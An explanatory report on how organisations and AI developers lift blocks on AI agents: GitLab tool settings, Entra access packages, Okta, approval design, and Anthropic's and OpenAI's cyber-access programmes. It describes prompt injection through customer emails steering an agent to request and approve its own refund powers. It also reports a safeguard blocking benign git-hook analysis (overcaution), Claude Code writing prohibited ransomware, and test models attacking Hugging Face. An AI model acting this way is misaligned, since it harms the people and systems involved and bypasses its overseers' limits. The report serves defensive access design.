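# How organisations grant AI agents permissions that were first blocked

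## What does it mean to block an agent's action, and what can a request change?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, changing records or sending messages. Organisations usually limit which files an agent may open, which systems it may change and how much money it may move. A limit that suited the agent's first job often blocks something its next job requires, and someone then has to decide whether to lift it. Company IT departments use the terms access requests and just-in-time access for this practice, while AI developers that relax their own safeguards for vetted customers use the term trusted access. Gated access is a plain term for all of these arrangements, in which someone permits a blocked action only after reviewing a request against stated conditions.

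In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that answers emails and is allowed to look up customers' orders but not to issue refunds. When the shop owes a customer money, the agent writes a note and a member of staff makes the payment. The notes pile up, and the customer-service team asks for the agent to be allowed to issue refunds itself.

### Agents, tools and permissions

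*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a defined set of inputs, such as one that searches the web or sends an email. The software around the model, called the runtime, starts the loop by giving the model a task and a list of tools. The model produces text, and if that text contains a tool request in the right format, the runtime extracts the tool's name and inputs, runs the tool, and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

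The model in the shop never touches the order records directly. It produces a request that other software carries out, and a block can work between those two steps. A block is a rule or technical limit that stops an agent from taking an action. A line in the agent's written instructions telling it not to issue refunds is weaker than a block. Pirch and colleagues point out that such guidance works only through the model, and that text the model reads later can override it. A customer's email could contain such text.

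A system also needs a way to recognise the agent its rules apply to. If the shop's agent logged in with a clerk's account, the payment system could not tell the agent from the clerk, so it could not apply a rule to the agent alone. An agent identity is the account or credential by which other systems recognise the agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes exploring ways for access systems to distinguish agents from people, and to link each agent to particular users so that someone remains accountable for what it does.

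*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is acting, from authorization, which determines whether the action is allowed. The shop's payment system may therefore recognise the agent and still refuse the refund.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between permissions, grants and approvals. A permission is a single allowed operation, such as reading orders. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. The paper also distinguishes having a tool available from having authority to use it. For example, the refund tool could appear in the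 agent's list even though the agent lacks permission to use it.

### Allow, ask or deny

When an agent attempts an action, the software in control can let it run, hold it until a person answers, or refuse it. GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store, test and release code, offers these outcomes as settings for each tool. It introduced the settings as a beta in version 19.1, released on June 18, 2026 (GitLab, 2026). Before then, according to GitLab, an agent approved for a project could use any of its tools, including ones that delete things.

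GitLab's help page *Agent tool governance* describes three settings for a tool. "Always Allow" runs the tool without telling the user. "Always Ask" pauses the agent and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. After a rejection, the agent may stop or try another approach. "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent, and the user never gets a prompt. If the agent's plan needs the tool, the agent receives an error message that governance policy has made it unavailable.

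"Always Ask" and "Always Deny" therefore differ mostly in who can approve the use of a tool. Under "Always Ask", whoever is using the agent at that moment can approve it. Under "Always Deny", that person can't, and may not even learn that the tool exists. Someone has to change the setting, which GitLab allows only certain roles to do. An owner of the top-level group, which holds many projects, sets the rules for all of them. A project's maintainers can make those rules stricter but not looser, so a project team that wants a tool its group has denied must ask the group's owner. Because the owner can lift the denial, "Always Deny" is not quite a hard block, meaning a block that no request through the normal route can lift.

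By default, tools that only read run without approval, tools that write or delete need approval, and no category is denied. If the shop used settings like these, "Always Ask" would require a member of staff to approve every refund, and "Always Deny" would cause the situation the team is complaining about.

A setting blocks an action only where some software enforces it. According to the known issues in GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the three settings have no effect when an agent works inside an automated job that builds or tests code on a separate machine. That machine's permissions apply instead. GitLab's issue tracker also describes a bug that stopped administrators' rules from affecting approvals in sessions started from the command line.

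### Where a block sits, and who can lift it

The AI model's developer sets the first limits. It trains the model to refuse some requests and may run separate filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Only the developer can switch these off, and some developers run verification programmes for customers with a legitimate need. Refunds would not normally trigger these safeguards, but a security firm's agent that looks for software flaws could well trigger them.

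An organisation's access system can also block an action, separately from the model. It records what each account may do, and the services behind it check requests against that record. Even if the model attempts the refund, the shop's payment system rejects it because the agent's account lacks the permission. Whoever is responsible for the payment system, or an administrator acting for them, can grant that permission. Large companies often have a formal way to request it, such as Microsoft's access packages.

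The software that runs the agent can also block actions. Examples include GitLab's tool settings and sandboxes, which are technical limits on the files, networks and commands an agent can reach. Depending on the organisation's setup, the person using the agent may be able to lift such a block immediately, or an administrator may have to change the configuration.

Different people set these limits, which may conflict. Surapani and colleagues describe layers of authority that run from the user, through the organisation that deploys the agent, to the agent, its helper agents and the tools. A user may ask for something the organisation forbids, or the organisation may make tools available that a particular user has no right to use.

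Lifting one block leaves the others in place. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it on. In the shop, a supervisor might approve a refund in the agent's software, but the payment system could still reject it. Or the payment team might give the agent's account permission to issue refunds while the agent's software still hides the refund tool. A team that wants a block lifted has to find out first which block it has hit, or it may persuade an approver who can't lift it.

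### Approving one action or granting a permission

If the shop's supervisor approves a $40 refund to one customer, the agent makes that payment but still needs approval for the next one. If the shop instead grants the agent permission to issue refunds, the next $40 refund goes out without anyone reviewing it. Approving each refund takes a person's attention every time, but that person can see the order, the amount and the customer. A grant saves that attention, but the approver has to judge a whole class of actions in advance, without knowing which refunds the agent will make.

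The approver has to understand what will happen if they approve. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the principle that a prompt should show the consequence of the action and a less intrusive alternative, and gives this reason: "An approval a principal cannot parse is not an approval". (A principal is a person or system that holds authority.) A prompt that read only "run refund tool" would fail that test, while one that named the customer, the amount and the option of store credit would come much closer to passing.

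Repeated approvals tend to turn into grants, because people tire of giving the same answer. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* proposes a file that records which commands to allow, prompt for or deny, so that developers don't have to approve the same commands in every new session. In its example, commands for npm, a tool that manages packages of code, run without a prompt, but publishing a package still prompts every time. Commands that use administrator powers are denied. Where rules conflict, the more restrictive one applies. The file saves developers from repeated prompts, but a developer who allows every command that begins with "npm" also approves commands they have never seen.

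### Least privilege and just-in-time access

Organisations usually block an agent from actions it could perform because of the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of the principle, that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) traces one line of related ideas back to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. The principle is meant mainly to limit damage. An accident or error can do less harm through a program that holds few privileges, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

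Saltzer and Schroeder paired it with a principle they credited to E. Glaser in 1965, that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions for allowing it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule that gives permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a faulty rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. GitLab's feature follows the principle in part. The agent gets no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, but GitLab states that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow".

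The 1975 paper contains an early version of the refund case. An airline's reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings but cannot print a passenger list. The airline withholds that permission so that a police request for a list goes to the right level of management for a decision. Saltzer and Schroeder also describe a system with no route for exceptions. When a member of the finance department falls ill, the manager has no way to give a colleague temporary access to the budget file.

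Giving managers the power to override every block would solve that problem, but nothing would then check the managers. The paper's remedy is a "prescript", Saltzer and Schroeder's term for a rule that someone must follow before access is permitted, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Their examples include recording who made a change, delaying it for a day, and holding it until a second person attempts the same change. They noted that the idea was hardly developed in computer systems of the time.

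*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that organisations rarely achieve least privilege in practice, and that agents reach resources through controls designed for people and services. An agent that summarises the open issues in one code repository needs two read-only tools. If its user then asks it to repair a failing build, it needs permission to change code. Any fixed set of permissions that covers both tasks is too large for the first. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

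Noyan measured excess permissions in a made-up company with six departments and fifteen possible permissions, each weighted by risk. Compared with an agent that held all fifteen, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small AI model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed raised the figure to 84.4%. However, in about a fifth of the 100 test tasks the model withheld at least one permission that the task required, and the 84.4% includes those wrong removals. Because the tasks were invented, the figures are weak evidence of how much excess real companies carry. They do illustrate why tight limits lead to requests, since an agent that lacks a permission its task requires must either fail or ask someone for it.

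Just-in-time access replaces standing permissions with temporary ones, issued when a task needs them and removed soon afterwards. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* gives the example of an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but whose standing permission lets them reconfigure it at any time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to agents with access to sensitive systems, whose permissions would last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. The shop's agent would then have no refund permission most of the time, and would receive one for a single order when a customer made a claim. The shop would still need a person or a rule to determine whether the claim justified the permission.

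## How does a request become a permission inside a company?

Microsoft's identity system, Entra, records a company's accounts and their permissions, and it now gives AI agents their own accounts. According to Microsoft, a new agent account starts with limited permissions and can gain more through an access package. An access package is a bundle of permissions with one set of rules about who may request it, who must approve the request and when the access ends.

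Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* argues against having an administrator add permissions to an agent's account by hand, because a direct grant skips approval and has no end date. Permissions then accumulate, and an attacker who takes over the account gets all of them. Access packages are most useful to a company with many similar agents, such as the fleet of customer support agents in Microsoft's example. The online shop has only one such agent, but its refund request can follow the same path.

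### Building the package

The administrator first chooses what the package contains. Microsoft lets a package for agents include security group memberships, directory roles (which carry powers over Entra itself) and API permissions (which let a program call another service). Microsoft says that Entra blocks agents from many of its most powerful roles and that no administrator can consent to them. A package for agents also can't contain application roles (which belong to a single business application), SAP roles or SharePoint site roles.

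Suppose the shop's clerks issue refunds because they hold a "refund clerk" role in the payment application. Under the rule about application roles, the agent can't get that role through a package. Instead, the administrator creates a security group, sets the payment application to accept refunds from the group's members, and puts membership of the group in a package named "Customer refunds". If the shop wants to limit each refund to $50, it has to set that limit in the payment application too, because the package controls who joins the group and for how long, but not the size of a payment.

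Next the administrator writes the package's policy. In Microsoft's instructions, the policy lets "All agents" request the package, so the shop's stock-counting agent could also ask for refund powers, and the approvers would have to notice that it doesn't need them. The administrator then picks one, two or three approval stages and names the approvers for each. The administrator can also add questions for the requester, and the approvers see the answers. The shop might ask which kinds of claim the agent will pay, and who will check its payments each week.

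The policy also sets when access ends. Microsoft's *Change lifecycle settings for an access package in entitlement management* lists a fixed date, a number of days or hours, or "Never" as the options. The shop picks 90 days, though the limit is 3,660, or about ten years. Entra makes temporary access easy but doesn't require it, and an administrator who picks "Never" recreates the standing permission that packages were meant to replace. The choice is also hard to correct later, because a new expiry date in the policy doesn't change grants that approvers have already made.

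### Three ways to ask

The agent can request the package itself. Its software sends the request to Entra when the agent needs the access. This is quick, but any justification in the request comes from a model that a customer's email may have influenced, so the approver can't treat it as independent evidence.

The agent's sponsor or owner can ask instead. In Microsoft's system, a sponsor answers for an agent's purpose and continued access, while an owner handles its setup and credentials. Every agent identity needs at least one sponsor. At the shop, the head of customer service is the sponsor and a developer is the owner. Microsoft says either of them can open Entra's request portal, find the package, select the agent and submit the request. The policy's approval and expiry rules still apply, according to *Entitlement Management Request Behalf* (2026), an entry on Daily.Entra.News, a site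 that logs changes to Microsoft's documentation.

An administrator can also assign the package directly, without a request, and Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of whether this skips approval. Microsoft's customer notice *MC847883* announced that from August 26, 2024, a designated approver would have to agree when an administrator assigned someone under a policy with an approval setting. The Chinese cloud edition of Microsoft's *View, add, and remove assignments for an access package in entitlement management* has a similar rule, and recommends avoiding it by adding a second policy that needs no approval and covers only the accounts in question. Microsoft has since removed the rule from its main documentation, along with a statement that direct assignment requires approval. An AI-written summary in Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* calls that statement inaccurate.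 The shop would have to test whether its own system enforces approval, but even if it does, an administrator who can add a second policy can avoid it.

### Approval, expiry and renewal

Under the shop's two-stage policy, the manager who runs the payment system decides first, then a security reviewer. According to Microsoft's *Approve or deny access requests in entitlement management*, each of them gets an email with a link to the request, which shows the account's name, the business justification and any start and end dates the requester gave.

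One approver's decision settles a stage, even if the policy lists several approvers. Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package* explains that a denial ends the request. Entra also denies the request if nobody answers within the number of days the policy allows, and the requester then has to start again. To avoid this, the administrator can name alternate approvers, who receive the request if the first ones haven't acted. Entra forwards it no sooner than a day after submission, and only if the policy allows at least four days for a decision.

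Suppose the head of customer service submits the request while the payments manager is on holiday. After two days Entra forwards it to the manager's deputy, who approves it, and the security reviewer then approves it too. On March 1 the agent's account joins the refund group, which lets the agent issue refunds until May 30.

Entra notifies the sponsor before the agent's access expires on May 30. For staff who hold packages, the emails go out 14 days and one day before access ends. The sponsor can ask for an extension if the policy permits one. If the sponsor does nothing, Entra removes the agent from the group on May 30, and the payment application starts rejecting the agent's refunds again. Access that nobody renews is therefore denied, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

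If the administrator has turned on a setting that requires it, the original approvers must confirm that the agent still needs the access before it is extended. Otherwise, a sponsor could renew the access every 90 days without anyone else reviewing it. A fixed end date in the policy gives some protection, because no extension can run past it.

If something goes wrong, the shop can end the agent's access before May 30. An approver can undo an earlier approval, which removes the access, if the company has the right licence. The sponsor can also disable the agent's account, and Entra then stops issuing the tokens the agent needs to use other services. If the head of customer service leaves the shop, sponsorship passes automatically to that person's manager, who will get the expiry notice but may not know what the agent does.

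The agent holds the refund permission for all 90 days, whether or not a customer has made a claim, so the grant is temporary but isn't just-in-time access. The administrator could set the package to expire after an hour, but then someone would have to approve a new request for almost every claim. An approval process that takes days is too slow for that, so packages suit recurring work better than single actions.

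### Who should approve

In Microsoft's example of a three-stage approval, an employee requests a package that contains confidential information. The employee's manager approves first, then the owner of the confidential resource, and then a security reviewer, who can reject the request because of risks that the resource's owner doesn't know about.

An agent's sponsor is like an employee's manager. A head of customer service who sponsors an agent, for example, knows why it needs to issue refunds and how many notes are waiting. But their own team is behind with its work, so they are poorly placed to question whether the agent should have the permission at all.

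The owner of the payment system knows what the permission allows. For instance, members of the refund group might be able to send money to any card, including cards that weren't used to pay for an order. The sponsor could easily miss this, since it isn't apparent from a package name like "Customer refunds". The owner also has to deal with the consequences of a bad grant, which is a reason to be careful, or even too careful.

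A central security team can see what an agent does across the company's systems. Its reviewer may know that this agent reads email from strangers all day, which makes permission to move money riskier than it would be for an agent that reads only the shop's own records. But the team probably knows little about refunds, and there will be delays if it has to review every request in the company.

For the shop, the sponsor should ask, the payment system's owner should decide, and security should take part because the permission moves money. If a company has only one approval stage, the system's owner is usually the best choice, since nobody else can say what the permission allows. A request to read the branches' opening hours hardly needs a security reviewer. Entra supports this division, because, as Microsoft describes, a company can let a resource's owners build packages for it and set the rules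 without the IT department. A later section covers the criteria for deciding.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In an access system, its simplest form is that whoever requests a permission can't also approve it. In Entra, for example, approvers can't approve their own requests.

The rule against approving one's own request matters even more when the requester is an agent. If a planted instruction in a customer's email leads the agent to ask for refund powers, the same instruction can lead it to approve the request. An honest mistake would carry over too, because the agent would judge the request with the same reasoning that produced it. Having a second agent decide would help only a little if it runs on the same model and reads the same email.

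An agent's sponsor can request access for it and may also take part in approvals, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). Microsoft's instructions for requests on behalf of employees also include steps for a manager to approve a request that a manager submitted. Entra's ban on approving one's own requests may therefore not stop a sponsor from both requesting the refund package and approving it. The shop can close this gap by leaving the sponsor off the list of approvers.

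Okta, which sells a competing identity system, has had a similar problem. In *Access Requests* (2024), a question on Okta's support forum, a customer reported that staff could approve their own requests when a company named a group's owners as the approvers. The customer's security auditors had flagged this. Naming a group as the approver instead avoided the problem, because Okta then didn't assign the approval to the requester. Okta may have changed this since, but a company would do well to test whether its staff can approve their own requests before relying on a rule against it.

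Separation of duties also applies to combinations of permissions. Suppose one package lets an agent record that a returned item has arrived, and another lets it pay refunds. An agent with both could record a return that never happened and then refund it. Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* explains how an administrator can mark packages as incompatible, so that an account with one can't request the other. Administrators can't assign the second package directly either.

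The check works in one direction, so the administrator has to mark each package as incompatible with the other. It applies only to new requests and assignments, so an account that already holds both packages keeps them until someone removes one. Entra can list such accounts.

Sometimes a company needs one account to hold both sets of permissions. Microsoft gives the example of someone who needs access to a test system and the live system at the same time. It suggests creating a third package that combines the permissions, with a shorter expiry, more frequent reviews and perhaps an extra approval stage. This is much better than temporarily switching off the check, because the exception has its own name and list of holders, which makes it obvious to an auditor.

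### Requests outside the package route

Software can also ask for access without a package, by showing its user a consent prompt. If only an administrator can grant the permission, Entra's admin consent workflow forwards the request to one. In April 2026 Microsoft listed as a known issue that this workflow didn't work properly for permissions that agents requested. Its FAQ still listed the problem in June, and Microsoft advised users to contact an administrator themselves.

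Agent accounts also can't start an interactive consent prompt, and an attempt returns an error, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026). A change to the documentation in August made this limit explicit. Administrators have to authorise in advance any permission that lets the agent act for a user. This is safer than letting an agent show consent prompts to busy people, but someone has to predict what the agent will need.

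The workaround, emailing an administrator, also loses most of what the package route provides. Entra enforces no approval stages or response deadline for an emailed request, and a permission that the administrator then grants directly has no end date. A company that wants every grant to expire has to tell its administrators to answer such emails with a package.

By default, Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other accounts. They list actions started by an agent's identity under the account type that ordinary software uses, and actions from an agent's user account as a user's. To find out which refund permissions went to agents, an investigator has to look up the accounts one by one or write a program to do it.

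### How Okta routes requests

In Okta, an administrator can link an agent to an application, where the agent can then act only on behalf of a signed-in user, according to Okta's *Govern access to AI agents*. In the shop, a clerk would request access to the payment application, and the agent could issue refunds while working for that clerk. Administrators control the agent's access to other systems through connections set by policy, as Okta's *Manage AI agents* explains. In Entra, by contrast, the agent itself can both request and hold the permission.

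Okta's arrangement ties each refund to a person, which helps with accountability. It suits the shop less well at night, when the agent answers emails and no clerk is signed in. A clerk who gets access to the payment application for ordinary work may also not realise that this gives the agent more access. Okta's *Request access to AI agents* recommends mentioning this in the application's description, where requesters will see it.

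For each application, the administrator sets who can request access, at what level and for how long, and the sequence of questions and approvals each request goes through. If a step is assigned to the resource's owner, Okta sends it to the application's owner. If that person isn't available, it goes to the agent's owner, provided only one agent is linked to the application. If neither is available, the step has no assignee, and an administrator has to find someone. This order is sensible, since the application's owner knows what the access does and the agent's owner has more interest in approving the request.

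Okta, like Entra, removes time-limited access automatically. It later added regular reviews of the agents' own connections, which it announced in July as an early-access feature. Okta (2026) said it added them because companies rarely revoke an agent's permissions when a project ends.

### How Microsoft reviews its own agents

Approving a permission is easier if someone has already examined the agent and its tools. Microsoft's internal IT department, Microsoft Digital, bases this examination on risk. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the department sorts agents by what they can do, which tool the employee built them with, which sources they read and how widely the employee wants to share them.

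| Building tool | What the agents can do | Review |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agent builder | Answer questions from documents in one SharePoint environment | None |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answer questions from documents, websites and preapproved sources | None |
| Copilot Studio | Complete tasks; custom agents can also change data | Security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI and building environment, for custom agents in the company catalogue |
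| Microsoft Foundry | Act on other systems through their APIs | The same, for agents in the catalogue or published as Teams apps |

Microsoft doesn't require a review for agents that only read and present information, because they can access only what their creator can. An employee who can't open the payroll file can't build an agent that reads it out. This reasoning doesn't hold for agents that can change data or take actions, so Microsoft requires more review for them. Local rules can require further review. One agent that answers employees' questions about IT and human resources also needed a review by European works councils, which represent staff, because it could access personal information.

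By these standards the shop's agent already did more than read, because it answers customers' emails, and letting it issue refunds would move it further up the scale. However, the number of people who share an agent would be a poor guide to its risk. Microsoft's scheme requires the full set of reviews for agents meant for wide distribution, but an agent with a single user can still pay out a lot of money.

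Microsoft also keeps checking agents after the first review. It expects professionally developed agents to meet its policies within 14 days of registration, and says agents tend to fall out of compliance when the policies change. An agent that belongs to one employee is deleted when that employee leaves.

Tools go through a separate review. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to software and data. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. According to Microsoft, before it approves a server, the server's owner must declare what it does, what data it touches, how callers prove their identity and where it runs. Reviewers check that the server matches the declaration, stores no passwords in its code and requires consent for any action that changes something. They then test it as an agent would use it,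 including with hidden instructions meant to mislead the model. Employees choose from a catalogue of approved servers.

An approval can go out of date if the tool changes. Microsoft has the agent's software compare a tool's description with the approved version each time it connects, and block the call if they differ. A changed description also triggers a new review. For the shop, this would catch a refund tool whose supplier added a function that pays money to new accounts, as long as the supplier updated the description. The comparison would miss a server that behaves differently from its description, so Microsoft also watches for unusual patterns of use.

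Microsoft says it is still working toward complete logging of tool calls and automatic blocking of unknown servers. It also reports that reviews have become faster and unapproved servers rarer, but it gives no figures, and it sells much of the software involved. Its account is better evidence of what a large company thinks is worth checking than of how many bad tools or agents the checks have stopped.

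## How do AI developers lift safeguards for approved users?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, let customers apply to have some limits relaxed for computer security work. Customers apply to the developer because nobody else can lift the limits it has put on its models. A company deciding whether to let its own agent issue refunds knows who is asking and owns the system involved, but an AI developer's customers are mostly strangers, and their agents usually work on systems it can't inspect.

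### Why developers block security work by default

Security teams look for software flaws to fix them, and criminals look for the same flaws to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The model would receive much the same text whether the code belonged to the person asking or they had copied it from a company they planned to attack.

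Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the models the company offers to everyone have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Customers can still use these models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. The safeguards are more likely to block requests to analyse malicious software or to write a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

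Developers rely on the model's trained refusals and on classifiers, which are filters that scan for signs of misuse. OpenAI says its classifiers can stop a request, slow it down or send it to a different model.

Switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, and these can still block almost all requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of how often models complied with such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, complied with 95.0%. The test covers only aggressive work, so it shows little about how much a team that analyses malware gains when the filters are off.

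A block can also stop an agent partway through legitimate work. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a programmer's work. The agent returned an error about "violative cyber content", with a link to an application form and a suggestion to switch to an older model. Anthropic took a few days to approve Helton's application, a long delay for an agent in the middle of a task.

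### How the programmes developed

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to do riskier security work, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, made a powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, available to organisations that secure critical software. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organisations were getting the model because Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release widely. The same month, Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on less powerful Claude models for vetted security teams.

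A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for customers at the highest level. The company wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

OpenAI has since become more cautious with its strongest models. In August it delayed a model called Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Fortune (2026) then reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced security capabilities. This followed a July incident in which models OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its latest specialised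 model on November 5 (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*) and offered it at first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026).

Anthropic, by contrast, had said it wanted to give many more organisations access to models as capable as Mythos, and on October 6 it combined Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one programme. An approved individual on a paid plan can now use a Mythos model for defensive work, while OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to organisations.

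Anthropic had some results to support the expansion. In an Anthropic survey, some of its Glasswing partners reported finding at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The survey doesn't show how many they would have found without Mythos, but it suggests that keeping the blocks in place for everyone would leave many flaws unfixed.

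### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, all of which include recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. Much of the work in the upper tiers is penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, or red teaming, in which they imitate a real attacker.

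| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, building exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
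| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

The online shop from the earlier examples could use an ordinary Claude model to review its checkout code. If the shop wanted an agent to confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it on a test copy of the site, it might need Defense access. If it hired a testing firm to attack the live site, the firm would have to apply, because Anthropic expects outside testers to join the programme themselves.

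An applicant for the Defense tier has to verify its identity, describe its security work and attest that it has basic account protections. The Red Team tier requires more evidence. A company with its own red team has to show that it runs a serious security programme, for instance through a current security certificate or a bug bounty scheme at least a year old. It must name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. It also has to supply the testers' professional certificates, public evidence of their work or a redacted test report.

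An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with no such evidence can qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, it publishes information about its services, at least two of its testers hold certificates, and it can supply a recent redacted report or client reference. Anthropic wants sources it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

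This evidence is much harder to fake than a statement of intent, but it favours firms with a track record. A firm that opened six months ago would need an accreditation, a vulnerability credit or something similar. A skilled tester working alone can't get Red Team access.

Anthropic reviews every applicant for the Specialized tier in depth with the US government. Even an applicant that runs a power grid has to show that it is authorised to test such systems, and explain what Red Team access doesn't let it do. For current models, Glasswing members move into this tier without a new application.

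On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limits of 75 and 25 users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. An organisation can replace people without reapplying, but in the upper tiers it can add only members of the team it named in its application.

While Anthropic reviews applications for an upper tier, it gives applicants any lower tier they already qualify for. Applicants can't edit or withdraw an application after submitting it. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

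Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This is a real drawback for security teams, whose requests may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic's early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their requests. Organisations with an existing exemption for certain powerful Claude models can now keep zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

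Approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A testing firm that serves clients needs a second approval for each service, and getting it takes about a week. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its access.

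Starting December 15, 2026, members with Defense access will need a sign-in method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, because a fake login page can capture an ordinary password and code. Anthropic will also stop accepting their long-lived API keys, the secret strings that software uses to identify its account. Anyone who copies such a key can use the account, which is especially dangerous if the account has relaxed safeguards. Until then, Defense members can use keys that expire within seven days.

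Some activities stay prohibited in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Approval doesn't affect Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology. A later section discusses the case for permanent prohibitions.

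Prohibiting a use in the terms doesn't always block it. Before October, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, among the things its filters would stop even for approved users. Helton's approval also excluded ransomware, yet Claude Code wrote it for Helton. This was one person's test of Opus 4.7, which is older than the models in the new tiers, so it doesn't show how well the current blocks work. But it shows why developers need to test their prohibitions with approved accounts as well as ordinary ones.

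### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. Its current terms replace those from June, which defined each level by a version of GPT-5.5. Under the current terms, unapproved customers get standard safeguards, and approved customers get Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking that a fix works. Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions.

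What Blue and Red allow depends on the model. All organisations with Red can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. A Blue customer who switches to one of the newer models may therefore find it refuses work the older one accepted. Anthropic's tiers avoid this problem by including new models as they come out.

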